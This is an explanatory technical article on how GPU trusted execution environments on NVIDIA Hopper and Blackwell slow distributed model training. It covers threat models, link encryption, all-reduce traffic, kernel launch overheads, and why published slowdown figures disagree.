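# How much GPU trusted execution environments slow distributed model training, and why reported figures differ

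## GPU enclaves, the training step and how a slowdown is stated

A GPU trusted execution environment, or GPU enclave, is a set of hardware protections that stops the operator of a machine from reading or altering what its graphics processors (GPUs) compute. A company that rents servers to train an AI model can use one to hide the training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the cloud provider. NVIDIA released the first commercial version in 2023 with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept the feature in the next generation, Blackwell. The protection slows training because the hardware and its drivers must encrypt data that travels between chips.

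Published figures for the slowdown in training range from a few percent to more than forty times. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, quote NVIDIA's technical brief as advertising "nearly identical throughput" on Blackwell, but their own training runs lost between 18% and 32% of throughput. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that training on eight GPUs took 1.11 to 1.24 times as long. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, emulated the encryption in software and found an average slowdown of 8.68 times on four GPUs, and of 41.6 times for the language model GPT-2-XL. These figures do not all measure the same thing or use the same unit.

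### What the enclave protects, and from whom

Encryption has long protected data on disks and data crossing a network, but not data in use. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, which creates and runs customers' virtual machines, can read the machines' memory. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the aim as preventing the host from reading or changing a customer's code and data, and preventing simple taps on the buses from leaking them.

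*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the GPU has to do this together with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller applies to data moving between the processor and the machine's private memory. The training program and the NVIDIA driver both run inside the virtual machine. Benchmarks usually switch the CPU and GPU protections on and off together. The system is in confidential mode when both are on and in normal mode when both are off.

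The design assumes a strong adversary. Gu and colleagues describe someone who controls the boot firmware, host operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, and who can watch and tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU. They can also load different firmware onto the GPU, reassign it from one virtual machine to another, or remove it from the server. Lee and colleagues also assume the adversary can physically probe NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Engineers routinely probe PCIe, the standard link between CPU and GPU, with bus analysers to debug new hardware.

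Some attacks fall outside the design. The operator can always cut the power, so nothing guarantees that a training run will finish. Opening a chip package to probe the connections inside is also out of scope, and would probably destroy the chip. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper physical attack, tapping the memory bus of recent servers with equipment costing under $1,000. They obtained passing attestations for GPU workloads that ran with no protection. Intel does not undertake to prevent such attacks, according to its security announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025). A customer therefore still has to trust the physical security of the data centre.

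Attestation lets a remote customer check what is running. Without it, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, an operator could run the workload unencrypted and claim otherwise. Gu and colleagues traced how the check works for an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at manufacture. When the GPU starts, it computes cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of its firmware and settings, and signs a report of 64 such hashes with a key derived from the burned-in one. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine confirms that a chain of certificates links the signature to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has revoked none of the certificates. It then compares the hashes with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware.

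If attestation succeeds, the user can mark the GPU as ready. Until then, the driver accepts no work, according to NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for its trusted computing software. Attestation happens before the first training step, so it lengthens startup but doesn't add to the time per step.

### Encryption on the links

The adversary is assumed to have access to the wires between the CPU and GPU packages but not to the inside of either package, so data needs encryption once it leaves a package. Inside the GPU the data is plain, because the arithmetic units cannot compute on ciphertext. The GPU's main memory sits in the same package as the processor, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out of the protected part. In a developer post on the H100, NVIDIA says that raw computing speed and memory bandwidth are therefore on a par with normal mode. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted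 "in GPU memory", but that wording is loose, and their own measurements show almost no slowdown in computation.

The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, follows the rule by encrypting traffic to its video memory, which is outside the package. Hopper servers with eight GPUs are an exception because they leave NVLink traffic unencrypted.

The cipher on the protected links is AES-GCM, which does two jobs. To hide the data, it cuts a message into 16-byte blocks and computes

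C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K(N, i)

where P_i is the i-th block of plain data, C_i the encrypted block, K the key, N a number that changes with every message, and ⊕ the bitwise exclusive-or. No block depends on another, so hardware can process many at once. To reveal tampering, it folds the encrypted blocks one by one into a running value,

X_i = (X_{i−1} ⊕ C_i) · H

where H is a constant that comes from the key and · is multiplication in a finite field. After a last block that records the message's length, the cipher masks the result and attaches it as a 16-byte tag. The receiver recomputes the tag and raises an error if the two differ. Both ends also advance N after each message, so an old message that an attacker sends again fails the check.

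Each step in computing the tag needs the result of the previous step. Lee and colleagues identify this computation as the part that parallelizes poorly on a GPU, and it contributes heavily to the slowdown they report. The sender encrypts each message once, and the receiver decrypts it once. Each operation takes a fixed amount of time plus an amount that grows with the number of bytes.

The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts data bound for the GPU and places it in a bounce buffer, which is shared host memory that both sides can access. Anyone on the host can read this buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks its authentication tag and decrypts the data into protected GPU memory. Results return by the same route in reverse.

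### One training step

Training repeats a loop, often millions of times. Each pass through the loop is called a step, and most published slowdown figures compare the length of a step with and without the GPU enclave.

At the start of a training step, the CPU assembles a batch of examples inside the confidential virtual machine, encrypts it and sends it through the bounce buffer. A batch of eight text sequences of 4,096 tokens (word pieces), at eight bytes per token, is about 260 kilobytes, while a batch of 1,024 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, at one byte per colour value, is about 154 megabytes. Encrypting the input therefore matters little for language models but can add noticeably to the total time for image models.

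In the forward pass, the GPU runs the batch through the model layer by layer and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed. According to Verma and Drean, the backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. When several GPUs share the work, they exchange results so that they all apply the same update. Finally, the optimiser, the rule for updating weights, moves each weight a little in a direction that should lower the loss.

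In practice, the gradient exchange can overlap with the backward pass. PyTorch's standard module for data-parallel training, which Lee and colleagues studied, sends gradients in pieces while the GPU is still computing the backward pass for the remaining layers. Encryption lengthens the exchange, but this adds little to the step time until the exchange outlasts the computation it overlaps with. Beyond that point, every extra millisecond of exchange lengthens the step. Two training runs with the same links and cipher can therefore have quite different slowdowns.

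Apart from the batch, an ordinary step moves little bulk data from CPU to GPU, but it does send many commands. Most important are kernel launches, each a command from the CPU for the GPU to run one function. Verma and Drean put the number at hundreds to thousands per step. In confidential mode, each launch must also cross the protected boundary, which adds overhead even when no training data goes with it. The GPU sends back small items, such as signals that a command has finished and the loss when the program logs it. Checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, are large but occasional.

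The heavy traffic is between GPUs, which exchange gradients, activations (the outputs of layers), or both. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights, so at four bytes each, the GPUs have a 6-gigabyte gradient to combine at every step. Current models are far larger.

### All-reduce on a ring of three GPUs

The most common exchange in training is all-reduce, a collective operation that sums a tensor (a block of numbers) across GPUs and gives each GPU the total. One standard method arranges the GPUs in a ring, where each GPU sends data only to the next. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with three GPUs. Each GPU splits its gradient into three chunks, a, b and c, so GPU 0 starts with a₀, b₀ and c₀, GPU 1 with a₁, b₁ and c₁, and GPU 2 with a₂, b₂ and c₂. Every GPU should end up with the totals A = a₀ + a₁ + a₂, B = b₀ + b₁ + b₂ and C = c₀ + c₁ + c₂.

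In the first two turns, the scatter-reduce phase, each GPU sends a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own share. On the first turn, GPU 0 sends a₀ to GPU 1, GPU 1 sends b₁ to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends c₂ to GPU 0. On the second turn, each GPU sends on the partial sum it has just formed, and every GPU ends up with one finished total. In the last two turns, the all-gather phase, the GPUs pass the finished totals round the ring to replace the partial sums.

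| After turn | GPU 0 holds | GPU 1 holds | GPU 2 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a₀, b₀, c₀ | a₁, b₁, c₁ | a₂, b₂, c₂ |
| 1 | a₀, b₀, c₀+c₂ | a₀+a₁, b₁, c₁ | a₂, b₁+b₂, c₂ |
| 2 | a₀, B, c₀+c₂ | a₀+a₁, b₁, C | A, b₁+b₂, c₂ |
| 3 | A, B, c₀+c₂ | a₀+a₁, B, C | A, b₁+b₂, C |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

If the platform encrypts NVLink, each arrow in this scheme requires the sending GPU to encrypt the chunk and the receiving GPU to decrypt it, even when a GPU only forwards the chunk. On the fourth turn, GPU 0 forwards A from GPU 2 to GPU 1, so it has to decrypt A and encrypt it again.

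With n GPUs and a gradient of S bytes, the ring takes 2(n − 1) turns, and each GPU sends S/n bytes per turn, or 2S(n − 1)/n bytes in total. This is 1.33 S for three GPUs and 1.75 S for eight, and it is always less than 2S. Lee and colleagues count 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU for each all-reduce, one encryption and one decryption per turn, which gives 8 operations for three GPUs and 28 for eight. The number of messages per GPU therefore grows linearly as GPUs are added, while the bytes level off because the chunks shrink. Much of the disagreement between published figures depends on whether the time grows with the number of messages or the number of bytes.

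### Ways to divide the work

How often the GPUs talk, and how much they send, depends on how the training program splits the job.

Data parallelism gives each GPU the whole model and a share of the batch. The GPUs all-reduce the full gradient once per step, usually in several pieces. The amount of data exchanged depends on the size of the model, not the batch, so a bigger batch per GPU means more arithmetic for the same exchange. The model has to fit on one GPU. Fully sharded data parallelism, a variant, removes that limit by having each GPU store only a slice of the weights and gather the others when it needs them, which adds exchanges.

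Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across GPUs. No GPU can finish a layer by itself, so the GPUs combine their partial results with an all-reduce in every layer, typically once after the attention block and once after the feed-forward block. The next block needs the combined result, so little computation can overlap with the communication. The traffic grows with batch size and sequence length.

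Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive groups of layers on different GPUs. Each GPU sends activations to the next one in the forward pass and receives gradients from it in the backward pass, with no all-reduce inside the pipeline. Large runs often keep several copies of the pipeline, however, and the copies must all-reduce their gradients.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism places the experts on different GPUs, so tokens travel to their experts and back in an all-to-all exchange, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Asad and Grunseid note that the extra delay on small transfers slows this exchange.

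Real training runs mix these methods, so a slowdown for "eight-GPU training" means little until one knows which of them the run used.

### Slowdown factor and throughput loss

Two measures of cost are in common use. The slowdown factor s is the time per step in confidential mode divided by the time per step in normal mode. The throughput loss L is the share of normal-mode throughput (examples or tokens per second) that disappears. For the same batch size, throughput is inversely proportional to step time, so

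L = 1 − 1/s and s = 1/(1 − L).

Asad and Grunseid report their training results as slowdown factors and write 1.13 as "13%", meaning 13% more time per step. Verma and Drean report throughput losses. Both kinds of figure appear as percentages, so comparing them directly makes the results from Verma and Drean look better than they are.

| As published | Slowdown factor | Extra time per step | Throughput loss |
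|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13×, Asad and Grunseid | 1.13 | 13% | 11.5% |
| 21% loss, Verma and Drean | 1.27 | 27% | 21% |
| 32.3% loss, Verma and Drean | 1.48 | 48% | 32.3% |
| 8.68×, Lee and colleagues | 8.68 | 768% | 88.5% |
| 41.6×, Lee and colleagues | 41.6 | 4,060% | 97.6% |

For a slowdown of s, the gap between extra time and throughput loss is (s − 1)²/s. At a slowdown of 1.05 the gap is about a quarter of a percentage point, which is negligible, but at 1.27 it is between five and six points. At the top of the range, throughput loss becomes a nearly useless measure, because losses of 88.5% and 97.6% look similar even though a run with the second loss takes almost five times as long as a run with the first.

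The slowdown factor is better for estimates because, unlike throughput losses, the extra times it is based on can be added together. Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds in normal mode, and confidential mode adds 10 milliseconds for launches and 10 for encrypted exchange, with no overlap. The slowdown is 1.20 and the throughput loss is 16.7%. Each delay alone would cause a 9.1% loss, and adding those two losses gives 18.2%, which is too high. The slowdown factor also shows how many more GPU-hours will be billed. At 1.27, the same training run needs 27% more.

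Figures written with a multiplication sign can also mean different things. Verma and Drean sometimes give the share of throughput that a run kept, such as 0.68×, so the slowdown is the reciprocal, 1.47. Lee and colleagues report an "8.68× increase" in time per iteration, which is a slowdown factor of 8.68. Taken literally, the phrase would mean 9.68 times as long, but they report one result as both a 62% increase and 1.62×, so their multiples are ratios of step times.

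## Finding out which links a platform encrypts

"GPU enclave" covers several configurations, which encrypt different links and slow training by different amounts. Before using a published figure, a reader needs to know the GPU model, the number of GPUs that shared one confidential virtual machine, and the driver. NVIDIA has released four main configurations for its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. They differ most in how they handle NVLink and the NVSwitches, the chips that join the NVLink connections in an eight-GPU server.

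| | One Hopper GPU | Eight Hopper GPUs (Protected PCIe) | One Blackwell GPU | Up to eight Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU traffic | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| What encrypts it | Software on the CPU, copy engines on the GPU | Same | Same | Same |
| NVLink traffic | None | Unencrypted | None | Encrypted by hardware in the GPUs |
| NVSwitch | Not used | Trusted | Not used | Not trusted |
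| First driver | 550.54.15 | 570 series | 580.65.06 | 590 series |
| Usable from | February 2024 | 2025 | August 2025 | By March 2026 |

Using multiple GPUs can increase overhead even for work that involves no exchange between them. Verma and Drean timed kernel launches and found that the overhead on Blackwell was about twice as large in multi-GPU mode as on a single GPU, while on Hopper the two were roughly equal. They could not explain the increase and left the question to NVIDIA. Overhead measured on one Blackwell GPU is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of a training run on eight.

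### The link between CPU and GPU

All four configurations encrypt traffic between the CPU and the GPU, in both directions, with 256-bit AES-GCM. Besides training data, this traffic includes command buffers and GPU functions, which the system encrypts and signs before they cross the PCIe bus, according to NVIDIA's post on the H100.

The GPU's copy engines have their own encryption hardware, but according to Verma and Drean, ordinary processor cores do the encryption work on the CPU side. Two benchmarks with the same GPU and different CPUs can therefore give different results.

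Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an alternative for Blackwell that uses the TDISP standard to replace the bounce buffer with encryption built into the link. It needs a compatible CPU, firmware and driver. In August 2025 the driver's release notes listed only bounce-buffer modes.

### One GPU or eight

In the single-GPU modes, a confidential virtual machine has one GPU and therefore no NVLink traffic. In the release notes for the first general version, NVIDIA (2024) warns that assigning several GPUs to one virtual machine "will produce undefined behavior". A benchmark in these modes includes the overhead of launches and of transfers from the CPU, but none of the gradient exchange that distributed training depends on.

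The phrase "eight GPUs in confidential mode" can still be ambiguous. With driver 580.65.06, NVIDIA began to support several confidential virtual machines on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. Such a server can have eight protected GPUs that cannot send data directly to one another. A cloud provider might serve eight customers this way, but the configuration isn't for training one model on all eight GPUs.

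Protected PCIe is a Hopper mode that places eight GPUs and four NVSwitches in a single confidential virtual machine. It supports no other arrangement. It protects the PCIe link but does not encrypt NVLink. In its general availability announcement, NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to "improve performance". Because data crosses the switches unencrypted, the customer has to trust them, and attestation in this mode checks the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

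Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, but Hopper's Protected PCIe mode does not. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* explains this difference to a user who believed that Hopper also encrypted NVLink, with a large slowdown. According to the reply, Blackwell has cryptographic hardware for NVLink that runs at close to the speed of the link.

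Some published descriptions can lead readers to make the same mistake. Asad and Grunseid write in their background section that on a multi-GPU system "the NVLink fabric between GPUs is encrypted". This is true of the Blackwell servers they tested but not of Hopper.

Exchanges between GPUs take extra time on Hopper. Verma and Drean measured a similar fixed delay per exchange on both generations, so most of that delay must come from something other than encryption on the wire.

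Overhead can also vary between software versions within the same mode. In its August 2025 notes, NVIDIA warned that version 2.26.2 of NCCL, its library for collective operations, could slow applications by up to 10% in Protected PCIe mode, and recommended version 2.26.3 or later. Someone who ran a benchmark with 2.26.2 might have attributed a slowdown caused by a software bug to confidential computing.

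The same NVIDIA notes list six of the driver's multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe mode. Multicast sends data once for the switch to deliver to several GPUs. A confidential Hopper run may therefore not have been able to use it, even though the switches were trusted. This complicates a contrast that Verma and Drean draw between the generations. They report that NVIDIA turns off multicast in Blackwell's confidential mode because the switches are outside the trust boundary, whereas Hopper's are inside it.

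### What Protected PCIe gives up

Protected PCIe still keeps out the host's software. The hypervisor assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to one virtual machine, so no other customer's machine shares the NVLink connections. This mode does not protect against someone with physical access who taps the NVLink wiring.

In another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether such an attacker could compromise the data. The reply confirmed that this was possible but gave three reasons why it would be hard. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to get an analyser that can decode it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert one. The modification might also disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the customer could notice. The reply described the mode as "an explicit tradeoff between performance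 and security" made to meet customer demand.

These are practical obstacles, and the first may weaken over time. *TEE.fail* tapped a memory bus, which follows a public standard, so its result is weak evidence of how soon anyone could tap NVLink.

How much an attacker would learn depends on how the training program divides the work. In plain data parallelism, the GPUs exchange gradients, not weights. Someone who recorded every summed gradient, and knew the starting weights and the optimiser's settings, could in principle recompute the trained model. This is a realistic worry for a company fine-tuning a public model, because the starting weights are public. Fully sharded data parallelism is worse, because slices of the weights themselves travel over NVLink. In tensor parallelism, the traffic includes activations, which depend on the training examples.

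Without AES-GCM, NVLink traffic also has no authentication tag, so an attacker who managed to alter a gradient on the wire would not trigger the check that catches tampering on the PCIe link.

Protected PCIe mode has a separate weakness on the PCIe side. AES-GCM becomes less safe as one key encrypts more data, so a long-running system should replace its keys from time to time. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed key replacement as unsupported in this mode, and customers had to restart the confidential virtual machine to get new keys. If the system first runs out of the numbers that make each message unique, the application crashes. A training run of several weeks therefore needs planned restarts from checkpoints, and a benchmark of a hundred steps does not include the time they take. The single-GPU mode on Blackwell also lacked key replacement at that date.

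### What Blackwell gains by encrypting NVLink

When NVLink is encrypted, someone tapping the wiring sees only ciphertext, and the receiving GPU can detect changes to a message. The customer also no longer has to trust the switches to protect the data, because a compromised NVSwitch could delay or drop traffic but couldn't read a gradient or alter one unnoticed.

The security gain and the loss of multicast both occur because the switch cannot read the numbers passing through it. It therefore cannot add them up, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves and send more messages. Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to fix the slow kernel launches on Blackwell, but they regard the loss of multicast as structural.

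NVLink encryption doesn't make up for weaknesses elsewhere. An operator who can forge an attestation, as *TEE.fail* did, could run the job with no protection, leaving Blackwell customers as exposed as Hopper customers. The encryption is most useful to a customer who trusts the CPU's protections but worries about people with access to the server's circuit board.

The choice between the platforms depends mainly on whether physical tapping is part of the threat. Both give much the same protection against a curious administrator or a compromised hypervisor, but a company that fears a well-funded attacker inside the data centre has a reason to prefer Blackwell, even if training is slower.

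### When each mode became usable

The dates matter because researchers could not measure a mode before NVIDIA released it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper first appeared in July 2023, when the H100's confidential mode was in early access. NVIDIA made the mode generally available in February 2024, with driver 550.54.15 and a limit of one GPU per virtual machine.

Protected PCIe became generally available in 2025, with the 570 series of drivers and version 1.7.0 of the server firmware. A June 2024 edition of NVIDIA's release notes already had a heading for the limitations of an "HGX Protected PCIe Mode" (HGX is NVIDIA's design for eight-GPU servers). Anyone who measured eight Hopper GPUs before general availability was using software that NVIDIA had not fully released, or was simulating Protected PCIe.

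The single-GPU mode for Blackwell's B200 became generally available with driver 580.65.06 in August 2025. NVIDIA's documents from that month conflict on the multi-GPU mode. The August edition of the white paper includes it among the modes that NVIDIA "currently supports", with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink. The driver's release notes are the better guide to what a customer could run, and they allow only one GPU per virtual machine, a limit described as temporary.

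In the forum thread on Blackwell encryption, one user started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and found that NVLink did not appear. The user was told that an upcoming release would enable it. A later message confirmed that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced on 3 March 2026 that it had verified the mode in production on B200 servers.

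NVIDIA's July 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists both the B200 and the newer B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. The tests in that post and those of Verma and Drean used driver 595.71.05, which NVIDIA released on 28 April 2026.

These dates explain one of the extreme figures. When Lee and colleagues studied distributed training, no generally available driver encrypted traffic between GPUs, so they emulated the encryption in software. Their setup matches none of the four configurations, since Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink and Blackwell encrypts it in dedicated hardware. Researchers could not measure actual NVLink encryption until the 590 drivers. In June 2026, Verma and Drean believed that theirs were the first public benchmarks of confidential computing on Blackwell.

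### Newer NVIDIA systems and other manufacturers

NVIDIA's product page for confidential computing now also lists the Rubin generation, which extends the enclave to a rack of 72 GPUs, and Confidential Bare Metal, for AI companies that rent whole servers and operate the software themselves. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the launch of the bare-metal option to 21 October 2026, after Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid, had published. Both pairs' slowdown figures come from virtual machines, so they may not apply to bare metal.

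A cloud product's name may not show which configuration a customer is getting. Google Cloud's Confidential G4 virtual machines, which IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reported as being in preview in April 2026, use the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container system list only a single-GPU mode for that card, but both single-GPU and multi-GPU modes for the B200. "Confidential Blackwell" could therefore describe either a G4 machine, where the card's single-GPU mode does not allow training across several GPUs over NVLink, or eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

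Google's service also runs on NVIDIA hardware, so it is not evidence about Google's own accelerators, the TPUs. AMD's SEV-SNP is a CPU feature, so its existence doesn't show that AMD's GPUs have an enclave. VentureBeat describes AMD's Helios racks as an open-standards alternative to NVIDIA's Rubin racks, but that description doesn't specify which Helios links AMD encrypts.

Anyone considering a non-NVIDIA accelerator would need the manufacturer's documentation of which links it encrypts, whether software or hardware does the encryption, and which driver first supports it. NVIDIA's slowdown figures can't replace that documentation, because they depend on details such as the bounce buffer and the NVLink hardware, which another manufacturer may handle differently.

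## Estimating the cost of traffic between CPU and GPU

Encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU slows every confidential training run, whether it uses one GPU or eight. Copying data adds delay in proportion to the number of bytes. Each command adds a mostly fixed delay, so the total grows in proportion to how many commands the CPU sends. For most training steps, the first figure to find is therefore the number of kernel launches.

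### One transfer through the bounce buffer

Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) studied an H100 in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. Data copied to the GPU is encrypted in software on a CPU core, passes through the bounce buffer and is decrypted on the GPU. Encryption limits the speed. Copies peaked at 3.03 GB/s, while a single core of the machine's Intel Xeon 6530 could encrypt at 3.36 GB/s. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra copying and the switches between the virtual machine and the host account for the difference.

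More CPU cores do not speed up encrypted copies between CPU and GPU, because the driver encrypts on about one core at a time for each GPU. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid copied data to the GPU at 10.2 GB/s with either one or four threads, and at 5.4 GB/s with sixteen.

Their speed is more than three times the Virginia figure, so 3 GB/s isn't a general limit. One core of their newer Xeon 6767P encrypted at 13.9 GB/s. Yang and colleagues used an older processor. They also fixed its clock at 2.1 GHz and turned off automatic boosting to get stable measurements, which probably slowed the encryption. Copies ran at about 90% of the single-core encryption speed on one machine and 72% on the other. Anyone planning a run can measure their own CPU's encryption speed with OpenSSL's speed test and expect copies to reach roughly three quarters of it.

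Small copies are much less efficient. Asad and Grunseid timed copies from 4 kilobytes to 64 megabytes, and a simple formula fits their speeds to within 10%:

time per copy ≈ 30 microseconds + bytes ÷ 10 GB/s

Setting up the cipher takes an estimated fixed 3 to 6 microseconds, so most of the 30 microseconds must come from other parts of the path.

By this formula, a 260-kilobyte batch of text takes 56 microseconds to copy. A 154-megabyte batch of images takes 15 milliseconds, or 51 milliseconds at the Virginia speed. Programs often convert the pixels to four-byte numbers before sending them, which quadruples the copy time.

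Saving a checkpoint also moves a lot of data. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 140 GB, which takes about 14 seconds to transfer at 10 GB/s and under 3 seconds at the 51.6 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured in normal mode. The difference of about 11 seconds would be negligible for a run that saves every hour. The slowdown can be larger when loading a model at startup. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of language-model serving on Blackwell, reports a 34-fold increase in load time.

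### Pinned memory and the two bounce buffers

Programmers usually speed up copies with pinned memory, which is host memory that the operating system will not move. In normal mode the GPU can read this memory directly, but in confidential mode the data must still pass through the bounce buffer.

On a B300, Verma and Drean found that the transfer speed of pinned memory fell from 55.7 GB/s in normal mode to between 4 and 11 GB/s in confidential mode. Ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s, which made it faster than pinned memory. Yang and colleagues found the two speeds nearly equal on the H100. They think confidential mode handles pinned memory through a mechanism for moving pages on demand, while Verma and Drean guess that NVIDIA has not yet optimised pinned-memory transfers. Neither explanation is confirmed.

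Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s for copies to the GPU in one part of their paper and 3.5 GB/s in another. Both numbers are close to the range that Verma and Drean saw for pinned memory, so the two tests may have used different settings. Many training programs pin their input batches, and these are worth timing with and without pinning.

The sources also disagree about which bounce buffer the driver uses. Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's general-purpose bounce buffer, as an example. Asad and Grunseid have better evidence because they traced the kernel. They found that SWIOTLB handled disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic, which went through buffers that the NVIDIA driver manages itself. They also counted 17,505 decryption calls while copying 8.25 GiB back from the GPU, about 517 kilobytes per call, which matches the size of the driver's buffers. Enlarging SWIOTLB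 may therefore help a job that reads its dataset from disk but shouldn't speed up copies to the GPU.

Unified memory lets the CPU and GPU share one address space and moves pages between them on demand. It is best avoided because it slows kernels. Yang and colleagues found that it made them run 5.29 times as long on average in normal mode. In confidential mode they ran 188.87 times as long on average, because the system encrypts each page as it moves, and in one program the factor was about 164,000.

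### One kernel launch

According to Verma and Drean, the CPU launches a kernel in normal mode by writing the command into a queue in host memory, where the GPU reads it. In confidential mode, the command needs a protected route.

Gu and colleagues traced such a route on the H100 between the driver and the GPU's system processor, a small controller on the chip. The driver encrypts the command and places it, with an unencrypted header, in a queue in shared memory. The system processor fetches, verifies, decrypts and executes the command, then returns an encrypted status message through a second queue. Asad and Grunseid attribute the extra time per launch to this route.

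Yang and colleagues found another cause on the CPU side, where the chain of function calls behind one launch grew from about 37 levels in normal mode to about 52 in confidential mode. Some of the added calls allocate bounce-buffer memory and convert private pages to shared ones. Others hand control from the virtual machine to the host and back, which Intel's protections make much slower. Verma and Drean likewise concluded that most of the launch overhead came from the setup before encryption. A faster cipher would therefore do little to speed up launches.

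The 2026 measurements on Blackwell put a time on each launch.

| What the test timed | GPU | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One launch, Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | about 12 µs |
| One launch in a rapid series, Verma and Drean | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | about 19 µs |
| One launch, then waiting for the result, Verma and Drean | B300 | 14 µs | 55 µs | 41 µs |

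Asad and Grunseid report the first result as "3.5×" because they divide the extra time by the normal time. Dividing the total time by the normal time (15.7 by 3.45) gives 4.55. Verma and Drean's 3.5 for the second row is calculated this second way, so the B200 slowdown is larger even though the two reported figures match. Comparing times in microseconds is safer than comparing ratios here, because the normal-mode times differ by a factor of two.

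Launch time also depends on the number of GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid repeated the test in a virtual machine with eight B200s, each launch took about 31 microseconds, and they advise treating 12 microseconds as a minimum. The slowdown is smaller on Hopper, where Verma and Drean put it at a factor of about 2.0 for a launch in a series and 2.6 for a launch with a wait.

### What the GPU can hide

The CPU normally adds kernel launches to a queue without waiting for earlier kernels to finish, and the GPU runs the kernels in order. Slower launches do not slow training as long as the queue never runs empty.

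Yang and colleagues put this into a formula for the total running time of a GPU program:

T = (1 − α) · copy + Σ (launchᵢ + gapᵢ) + Σ (1 − βᵢ) · (runᵢ + queueᵢ) + other

Here copy is the time spent moving data, and α is the share of that time that overlaps with other work. For kernel i, launchᵢ is the time the CPU takes to launch it, and gapᵢ is the wait before the next launch. The kernel waits queueᵢ for its turn on the GPU and then takes runᵢ to execute, and βᵢ is the share of this time that overlaps with launching. The last term covers allocating and freeing memory and any remaining waits.

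They then measured each term on standard GPU programs, with and without confidential mode. All runs used virtual machines, so the ordinary overhead of virtualisation cancels out.

| Part of the running time | Confidential time ÷ normal time, on average |
|---|---|
| Copying data | 5.80 |
| Launching a kernel | 1.42 |
| Gap between launches | 1.43 |
| Kernel waiting in the GPU's queue | 2.32 |
| Kernel running, without unified memory | 1.0048 |
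| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 |
| Freeing memory | 10.54 |

The fifth row shows an increase of 0.48%, which supports the claim that computation inside the GPU has almost no overhead. The launch figure is an average over very different programs, and the worst case was 5.31 times, in a program with only ten launches. The first few launches of any kernel are much slower than later ones, so short programs show larger slowdowns. Yang and colleagues also ran the GPU in a developer setting that exposes performance counters. Asad and Grunseid warn that a similar debug mode adds overhead, so the launch times may be slightly high.

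The large memory allocation overhead in the table matters less in training. Frameworks such as PyTorch keep GPU memory and reuse it, so most of the overhead occurs in the first few steps.

A simplified version of the formula shows when slower launches lengthen the running time. Suppose the CPU launches kernels without pause, and each launch takes 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, the B200 times from Asad and Grunseid. If each kernel runs for 100 microseconds, running a kernel takes longer than launching one in both modes, so the program takes the same time in each. If each kernel runs for 10 microseconds, kernel time limits the program in normal mode but launch time limits it in confidential mode, and the program takes 1.57 times as long. If each kernel runs for 2 microseconds, launch time limits the program in both modes, and it takes 4.55 times as long.

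Yang and colleagues found that long kernels almost completely hid the slower launches in some programs. In others, the launches determined the running time. These included one program with 1,611 launches and one that launched the same short kernel 254 times in a loop.

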